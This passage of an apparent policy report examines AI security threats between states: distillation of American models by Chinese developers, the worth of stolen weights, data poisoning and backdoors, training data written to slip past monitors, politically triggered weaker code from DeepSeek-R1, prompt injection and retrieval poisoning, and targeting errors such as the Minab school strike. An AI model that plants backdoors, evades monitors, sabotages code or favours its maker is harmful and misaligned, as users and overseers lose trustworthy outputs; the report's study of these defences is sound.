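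In the warning, the agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns. Based on public information, this looks more like companies copying competitors while their government allows it than a state spying operation.

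The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but DeepSeek had already stated that the figure covered only the final training run. Most of the American models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's sources, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, so DeepSeek can only have used their answers to train later versions.

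Anthropic's account has the most numbers. Anthropic attributes campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese developers with high confidence, and gives totals for five of them. An exchange is one request and the model's reply. Because the periods differ, the last column gives a daily average, assuming that May to July means all 92 days.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
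|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The campaigns that American companies disclosed in February came to about 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, according to Just Security, an online journal of security law. Alibaba's total is more than nine times that. Alibaba mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, the working that the model writes out before it answers. A model trained on this reasoning learns how to approach a problem as well as what to answer. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material in three versions of its Qwen model.

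Some of the exchanges were not used to train other models. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude to help with their research. The totals therefore measure how much these companies used Claude and overstate how much they copied.

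Blocking accounts has had limited effect. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second set. Some developers don't need accounts because they can buy saved conversations from resellers, whose customers may not know that their conversations were kept. Stronger safeguards worked better in one case. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its staff thought were less well protected. But Fable may also have been copied, as the three agencies accuse Moonshot of using its answers to train Kimi K3.

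The agencies also suggested that companies give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. A company could do the same to any customer, by mistake or on purpose, and a foreign ministry that relies on an American model would have trouble noticing.

### Whether the copies reach the Chinese military

Just Security argues that the American government's main reason to act is to keep copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The most direct support comes from a review of more than 80 academic papers and patent applications by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), the review found that several institutions with military links had used the outputs of American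 models to train their own systems for defence. Papers and patents are much better evidence of what researchers tried than of whether soldiers now use the results.

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anything they learned from Claude is available to the armed forces of China and every other country. The Chinese military may therefore not need a special arrangement to get it.

Copying also became a security failure for the copiers' own customers. In one case Anthropic found, a user it judged likely to have links to the People's Liberation Army asked Moonshot's Kimi to examine surveillance records of one person's movements, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Moonshot sent the request to Claude. The user unknowingly got help from an American model, and Anthropic was able to see a Chinese surveillance operation, which probably no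 one in China intended. DeepSeek similarly passed on requests that exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

### What a stolen model is worth

The advantage of stealing a model is roughly the time the thief would otherwise have waited for one as good. For a model already on sale, that wait depends on how far behind open-weight models are. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a range of general tests. In October, the research group Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in hacking skill, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. DeepSeek's own report on its V4 model, quoted by Lawfare, put that model three to six months behind the best.

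If state B steals the best model that a company in state A sells to the public, B gets a model three to seven months ahead of the best one it could have downloaded for free. The higher figure applies if B wants the model for hacking. If B instead steals a model that the company plans to release in five months, the lead is eight to twelve months. B may gain less if its own developers have unreleased models better than the open ones, as Chinese developers might. If American companies managed to stop the distillation of their models, open-weight models might fall further behind, which would make stolen weights more valuable.

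This example assumes that the theft succeeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows how to include the chance that it fails. Each route to an equivalent model, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, has a rate, which is the expected number of successes per year. A rival gets the model by whichever route works first. If the rates are constant and the routes are independent, the average wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates.

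Suppose B would match the public model in six months on average without stealing anything (a rate of 2 a year), and its spies alone would take two years on average (a rate of 0.5). The combined rate is 2.5, so the average wait falls from 6 months to 4.8. For an unreleased model that B would otherwise match in a year on average, the same spies raise the rate from 1 to 1.5 and cut the wait from 12 months to 8. They save B about five weeks on the public model and four months on the unreleased one. On these invented but plausible numbers, a developer with limited money for security should spend most of it on models it has not yet released.

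B also has to run the model it stole. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model cost less than half a cent to run per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If B used its copy to read 10 million intercepted messages a day at 1,000 tokens each, it would pay up to $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. That is less than a quarter of what GPT-4 cost to train and well within the budget of a large intelligence service. But the price is two years old, and AI agents, which work through many steps, use far more tokens than reading messages does. The estimate also assumes that B can get the chips. Lawfare notes that Chinese firms cannot yet make as many chips as Nvidia or match the quality of its best ones.

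### Whether theft can erase a national lead

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. But besides having the best model, a national lead in AI also depends on how many copies a country can run and how well its institutions use them, and stealing the weights does not provide either.

Much of the Maven system lies outside its AI model. A rival with a perfect copy of Claude would still have lacked Maven's data feeds and the software that connects them. The Pentagon kept Maven when it dropped Claude, so the model was one of the easier parts to change. One official's complaint about GenAI.mil shows that even the owner's staff can struggle to use the AI they have.

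The argument that theft matters less than feared is convincing for large organisations such as armies, but less so for small expert teams. A hacking unit already has trained people and a list of targets, so it can use a better model as soon as the model is running. It also needs far fewer chips than it would take to put AI in every office in an economy. Theft could therefore remove most of a state's advantage in hacking and in reading intercepted messages, while barely reducing its wider lead.

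The value of a stolen model or training method also depends on who steals it, because using it takes chips, data and engineers. These are scarce in most countries, but China has plenty of data and engineers and is short mainly of the best chips. A small state could do little with a stolen training method except sell it to a larger one. Most small states would do better to use a free open-weight model than to run an expensive spying operation that gains them a few months.

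A stolen model falls further behind with each new release, so the thief can keep up only by stealing again or by learning to build equally good models. Stolen methods may therefore matter more in the long run than stolen weights. The worst case for the leader is an intruder who stays inside a developer's network for years and copies each new model as the company finishes it. The leader would keep paying for the research, but its lead in models would shrink to the time a copy takes. The rival would still have to obtain the chips to run them.

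## Hidden sabotage of a model during its making

An intruder who can copy a developer's model may be able to change it instead. This would give a rival some influence over the model its enemy relies on, rather than a model of its own. Sabotage may not require a break-in, because developers train their models largely on text and code from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from trillions of words, mostly collected from the web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples to turn the model into a useful assistant. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls poisoning the pretraining data a "spray and pray" operation. An outsider can do it but can't control whether the planted text gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Poisoning the post-training data usually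 takes an insider, who can study the filters and write material that passes them.

A saboteur can also train the model and hand it over finished. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, where the victim trains the model. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model from a rival country is exposed to model poisoning because the maker controlled every step of the training.

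### From a weaker model to a disloyal one

Banerjee and Aarne sort these attacks by what they do to the model. Some only degrade it, for example by making it less intelligent or more expensive to run. Developers constantly measure their models on standard tests, so they would probably notice a large drop in ability. Banerjee and Aarne expect few such attacks until AI becomes central to weapons.

Other attacks make the model serve the attacker. The mildest give it a political slant, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party's view of events. Evaluators can find a slant by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics, because it shows up in ordinary answers. Removing it is harder, since developers can't easily trace it to particular training texts and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

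A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers have built many backdoors in laboratories, and Banerjee and Aarne also cite a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text gave users a way around the model's safety limits. So one person alone could plant text in a leading model's training data, although getting past a chatbot's refusals is a much smaller feat than sabotaging a weapon.

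The most serious kind of sabotage is a secret loyalty, in which a model would pursue an outsider's aims in many kinds of situations, without a trigger, and hide that it was doing so. This is still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do it, but AI agents have become more capable since. They were also unsure whether anyone could create a secret loyalty through public data, because it may require precise control over what the model learns. A company's own executives would find it easier, since they can often override its security controls.

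A faintly similar bias has turned up by accident. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans described asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower odds when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its maker, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Nobody is known to have planted this bias, and skewing a forecast is far less serious than scheming, but users who expected an objective answer had no warning of it.

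### How much planted data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the same small number of documents could poison every size of model tested. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make bigger models harder to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

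The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results don't show that 250 documents could subvert a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more data. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly as training on clean text continued.

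Filters make the attacker's job harder, though perhaps not hard enough to prevent an attack. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion parameters and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. If 250 documents still had to get through, the attacker would need to plant 250,000. That would be only 0.00029 percent of the training data, but the attacker would have to write and spread a thousand times as much material as without the filter, and do so without anyone noticing a pattern. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could succeed with far fewer documents.

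Checking a dataset on its own can also miss a danger that appears only when it is mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training for as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

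Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine a task (continuing a list of numbers) with a name (Michael), so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so the name is the only explanation left. In a simplified version, the share of the hidden trait that appears when the model sees the name is

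L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a measures how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and c measures how hard it is to link the trait to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness of 76 percent to the measured 72 percent is not evidence for the idea.

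The researchers also tested a harmful trait. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model cheating on its tasks, with an instruction to cheat. With that instruction present, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful aims its makers did not intend, compared with 4.3 percent before the training. When the researchers mixed clean examples into the training data, the figure rose to 15.7 percent, but under a normal instruction it stayed near the original level. The language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and they did not cover pretraining. But a government that tests a contractor's dataset before adding clean data could approve it and then create the backdoor by mixing the two.

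Automated screening has a similar weakness. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on real training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker would have to steal or imitate. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models. In *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, Voss (2026) reports that the effect also appeared in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may not be limited to small models. But a spy service would want a specific fault it could use,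 which is harder to produce than general bad behaviour.

### Weaker code on political cues

DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, already writes less secure code for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested it for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of an opening instruction, most of which said whom the code was for, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Security flaws appeared in 19 percent of the programs when the instruction did not say whom the code was for, and severe flaws appeared in 27.2 percent when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

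Each version of the instruction produced 250 programs, so the Tibet figure means 68 flawed programs compared with about 48. With 121 versions, chance could produce a few gaps that large. Chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern, because mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also led to weaker code. The model refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without an outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

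CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line may have led it to associate politically sensitive words with something bad, and so to write worse code when they appear. The effect is smaller than the ordinary differences between models. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives flaw rates of 16 percent for one Western model and 51 percent for another when there is no political cue. A ministry would therefore improve its security more by choosing a good coding model than by keeping sensitive words out of its requests. But the result shows that one group of customers can get worse code from a model without being told.

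### A coding model that fails one country's contractors

Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence doing something similar on purpose in 2028, when a handful of coding agents write nearly all new American software. In their scenario, spies break into an AI company, learn how its filters work, and fill public code repositories with material that will get past them. The company's next coding agent then adds subtle flaws whenever the surrounding code looks American. Banks, government agencies and defence contractors use it for nine months before anyone notices.

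Suppose state B tries this against contractors in state A, using a model made in A. B first has to get its material into the training data. Publishing it costs little, but B won't know whether it worked until the model comes out, and by then the developer may have changed its filters or dropped the source. Breaking in to study the filters improves B's odds, but it also gives A a chance to catch B's spies.

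The behaviour then has to survive post-training, when developers try to make a coding model write more correct and secure code. The model also has to recognise its targets from the code it is given. If B picks a broad cue, such as a common American style of writing comments, the flaws may appear in the developer's own tests and in software that B's own companies use. A narrow cue avoids this, but it reaches fewer contractors, and B has to know in advance what their code looks like.

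Next, the flaws have to get past the contractors' checks. They are somewhat harder to spot because AI-written code has so many ordinary mistakes, but a contractor can have another company's model review the code. Finally, B has to find the flaws in finished systems and use them before someone repairs them. It knows what kind of flaw to look for but not where the flaws ended up, and the most valuable software may run on networks that B can't reach. Other states could also find the flaws, just as someone else took over the weakness in Juniper's firewalls.

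If each of these five steps independently had a 70 percent chance of success, the whole plan would work about one time in six. B could try again with each new model, and would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The 70 percent is invented, but the example shows why the plan would suit a patient intelligence service better than a government that needs results by a certain date.

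The discovery could harm A more than the flaws themselves. If the sabotage had raised the share of flawed programs from 19 to 22 percent, about one flawed program in seven would be B's work, and A would have no easy way to tell which. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a round-up of research papers, describes a test in which auditors looked for sabotage in 11 sets of AI research code. The best AI auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people working with AI did slightly worse.

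Banerjee and Aarne expect that A would have to rewrite years of software from scratch. That is probably too pessimistic, since A could start with its most important systems, check them with a different model and fix every flaw it found, whoever had caused it. Even so, the work could take many engineers away from other projects for months, and meanwhile A's armed forces would not know which of their systems to trust. B could cause some of this trouble just by claiming to have poisoned a popular model, because A could not quickly disprove the claim.

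### Whether the victim would catch it

The training that developers do after a model is poisoned may work best against crude sabotage that tests would have caught anyway. In 2025 OpenAI found that small amounts of further fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, could reverse misalignment that had spread from a narrow set of bad examples. But bad behaviour that appears in response to ordinary questions is easier to notice than a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues cite experiments in which the standard remedies removed bad behaviour on ordinary questions but left it in place when a question resembled the original training material.

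Tests for a backdoor depend on guessing the trigger. If A's testers suspected the right one, they could compare programs the model wrote with and without it. About 2,800 of each would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed programs from 19 to 22 percent, and AI can write and grade that many cheaply. If they never thought of the trigger, more of the usual testing would not help.

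Auditors have practised on models with planted faults. In one exercise, Anthropic used three models that sabotaged their work and two that did not. A human auditor working with AI tools put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three and below 50 percent for the other two. An automated auditor working alone found only one of the three, although none of them tried to hide. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a harder Anthropic exercise, in which researchers had to find the hidden aim of a specially trained model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents later uncovered hidden goals in tests. These exercises suggest that audits can find some planted aims, but a spy service would work hard to hide its own.

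Banerjee and Aarne doubt that auditors who see only a model's answers would find a backdoor. They want auditors to examine the model's internal workings too, which requires access to its weights. A government can get that access by choosing a foreign open-weight model, but the foreign maker had ample opportunity to tamper with it. If the government chooses a private model from a friendly company instead, it usually has to trust the company's own inspection.

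Records of where each piece of training data came from can help a developer trace a fault and retrain without the bad material. A digital fingerprint of the weights shows whether anyone has swapped or changed the finished model, but it cannot reveal poisoning that happened during training, because the fingerprint is taken from the already poisoned model.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying from several developers and having their models check one another. This would work well if the models' faults were independent, but AI companies train on much of the same public text and on one another's models' answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that data poisoning of the kind hidden in the number lists can pass between different base models, even after the data has been screened by filters set up to detect the poisoning and completely reworded. Companies that distil a rival's model may therefore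 copy hidden faults along with its abilities.

The risk of exposure also restrains attackers. Poisoned text can stay online for years, where researchers may find it, and a government that is caught could face sanctions or retaliation. A government that forced one of its own AI companies to plant a backdoor could ruin that company's sales abroad. But most of Crypto AG's customers kept buying despite strong hints that its machines were rigged, and a government that expects a war may care less about future sales. A backdoor saved for the first day of a war only has to work once. B could not use it as a threat beforehand, though, because A would start looking for it.

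## Misleading or disabling a model in use

A government that checks a model's training data and guards its weights can still lose control of what the model does, because a model in use takes in new material every day. An enemy can mislead the model by influencing that material, or disable it by cutting it off from its users, without having access to the developer.

### Instructions hidden in documents

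A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and nothing inside it reliably distinguishes a user's command from a sentence in a stranger's email. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate the problem, and advised them to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

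In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads its user's email and files. An outsider could send an email containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

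*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes the largest public test published in 2026. It was a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 frontier models working as agents. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. About 3 percent of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

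An enemy can try more than once, though. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from a set of especially strong attacks run by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt worked against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, but at least one of ten attempts worked in 33.6 percent and at least one of a hundred in 63 percent. Newer models have since replaced the models tested and may resist better. Attackers in a test can also see what fails and adjust, while a spy who plants a document for a foreign ministry's AI agent usually gets no feedback.

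Claims about defences need the same care. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

Little testing of military systems has been made public. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses. Copilot listed prompt injection among the risks, but the paper did not measure it. In January 2025 the Pentagon announced results from a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and analysts probed three language models for use in military medicine and produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. Neither exercise shows how often prompt injection succeeds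 against Maven or GenAI.mil, so the commercial figures are the nearest guide.

### False sources and text written for machines

An enemy can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and an enemy can add false texts to that collection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90 percent of the time. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and had to state the false answer plainly. The researchers knew the questions in advance, which a spy often wouldn't. But a filter that looks for hidden commands would find none in these texts.

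The Pravda network may be an attempt to do this to every chatbot at once. It consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that they were really meant to be picked up by the software that collects text for AI models.

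Researchers disagree about whether it has worked. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their 450 answers and linked to the network's articles in 56. A few months later Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that only 5 percent of the 416 answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often to debunk them. The paper concludes that the chatbots referred to the sites mainly when few reliable sources had covered the question.

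Much of the gap probably arises because NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to be pushing, and a third of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to produce propaganda. Neither study separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching the web, so neither shows that the network has changed any model's weights. Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is only mildly reassuring for an intelligence service, because its analysts often ask about things that few reliable sources cover, such as where an obscure brigade has moved. A handful of planted pages could supply most of the available answers to such questions.

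### Decoys

Armies were deceiving enemy sensors long before AI. They use camouflage to hide real targets and decoys to present false ones. Ukraine, for example, built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at them.

Simple tricks can also fool image-recognition software. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that Russia had laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and that many computer-vision models then struggled to recognise them as aircraft. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a Pentagon test in which eight Marines tried to reach a machine trained to detect people without being detected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The machine detected none of them, though a person would have noticed the Marine dressed as a tree.

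*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Maven in 2024. The software has probably improved since. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting still catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

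Adding a language model could help, since it can compare a picture with other evidence and flag that a supposed missile battery has never sent a radio signal. But it can also leave out a label's uncertainty when it writes the label into a sentence, and a reader who never sees the picture then has no reason to doubt the label.

### One planted report, from source to commander

Suppose state B wants state A to waste missiles on an empty factory. The steps below are invented but based on how Maven combines sensor feeds, uploaded documents and human approval.

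1. B puts a story on a small local news site, with a photograph of an air-defence battery beside the factory. Two other sites that B controls copy it. An AI agent working for A collects all three. A person who looked up the owners of the sites could stop the report here.
2. A language model translates the stories and summarises them as "three local outlets report a battery at the factory". An analyst who opened the originals would see that they share the same photograph and much of the same wording.
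3. The analyst uploads the summary to the targeting system and asks for likely battery positions. The factory now appears beside intelligence from satellites and intercepted signals. A colleague could ask whether anything other than the three stories supports it.
4. A satellite passes over. B has parked a plywood launcher in the yard, and the computer-vision model draws a box around it. The person who confirms the label may be the last to look closely at the picture.
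5. A targeting officer sees a ranked target with two kinds of evidence behind it. In the American system, the officer can ask for target vetting, a separate check of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this step is optional.
6. The commander approves the strike. By this point the commander would have to ask where the first report came from to discover the trick.

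Adding more checks helps much less when the checks aren't independent. If three people each had a 50 percent chance of spotting a deception, and each examined the original evidence independently, the deception would get past all three one time in eight. If they all relied on the same summary, they would tend to miss the same clue, and the deception could get past them nearly half the time.

Checking also takes time. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each member of a 20-person cell. American planners had prepared many of their first-day targets in Iran before the war, which spread out the work, but later targets came faster. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials as saying that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that the humans may be unable to keep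 up.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). A private American firm that traces cryptocurrency had already pointed to North Korea.

Binance described a months-long intrusion in which attackers held fake job interviews and tampered with a program that developers download. The attackers also used the company's internal AI tools to help reach the devices of the engineers who looked after its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). By 31 October the exchange said it had replaced 98 percent of the affected token assets.

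Security specialists disagree about how much AI mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the victim's own AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites experts who believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That may well be true of the group in general, but it is weaker evidence about this theft than the company's own account.

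Segal's view fits the known facts better, although they don't establish how important the tool was. If the attackers could have reached the engineers some other way, the tool only saved them time. The public descriptions don't make clear whether the attackers manipulated the model with planted text or simply gave it instructions from an employee's account, which would require no flaw in the model. Either way, an internal assistant can give an intruder access meant for staff. Any agent built by Pentagon staff that has access to other systems could help an intruder in the same way. A ministry could not replace lost secrets, whereas Binance could replace most of what it lost within days.

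### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Munitions experts recognised the remains of a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to have among the countries fighting. President Trump denied responsibility. In May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the strike on the school "correlated" with an American one, but would not say that American forces were at fault.

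Most of what is known about the military's inquiry comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but satellite pictures show that a wall separated them by 2016.

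Later reports explained why nobody had corrected the error. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, The Decoder wrote, citing the Los Angeles Times. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The targeting software also warned users to re-verify old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that the military had ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

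The evidence on AI's role in the Minab school strike in Iran has shifted. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed humans, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, officials familiar with the investigation listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, along with old intelligence and compressed timelines, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

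These accounts can all be true. Maven may have put the school on a list because the database labeled it a military site, and people may then have approved it without checking. In that case, the software would have played a part in the strike, but the mistake would have come from the database. No public evidence establishes that Claude or any other language model selected the school.

Investigators could tell the possible causes apart by looking for different traces:

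| Cause | What would point to it | What is publicly known about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | An entry that was right when someone wrote it and then went out of date | Strong evidence |
| Human error | People who had a warning or a correction and did not act on it | Strong evidence, from unnamed sources |
| Model error | A wrong recommendation even when the model has correct data | No public evidence |
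| Enemy manipulation | A false source, an unauthorised change to a record, or an input that an enemy prepared | No public evidence |

The first two causes overlap at Minab, since the data stayed wrong because people and their databases failed to correct it. Manipulation is a poor explanation because the record was accurate when American analysts made it, so Iran would not have needed to plant it. The 2019 note also shows that correct information was available to the analysts.

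In a harder case, investigators would have to rerun the same version of the model on the same inputs, then correct one record or remove one suspect document at a time. If the target disappears from the list when they correct the old entry, that entry caused the recommendation. If it disappears when they remove a document that nobody can trace, they should suspect an enemy. This works only if somebody saved the inputs, the user's requests and the exact model. The Pentagon has replaced Claude since the strike, so an inquiry that started now would depend on what the Pentagon had kept.

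This kind of disaster can happen without AI. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the pseudonymous writer dolos, compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when planners had the wrong location for their intended target and their databases did not show where the embassy was. AI can make such errors more frequent by letting a force work through an old target list faster.

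AI could also help to catch targeting errors. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. This might have saved the children at Minab, whose school had a website and a local business listing. But an enemy can edit public listings. If the software removed every flagged target automatically, B could protect a missile depot by listing it as a school, and a commander who found out might start to ignore real warnings.

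### Disabling the model

A model is also useless if its users cannot reach it. Data centres are large, need a great deal of power and cooling, and are much easier to hit than bunkers. In the first days of the Iran war, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon's cloud division confirmed all three incidents. It reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

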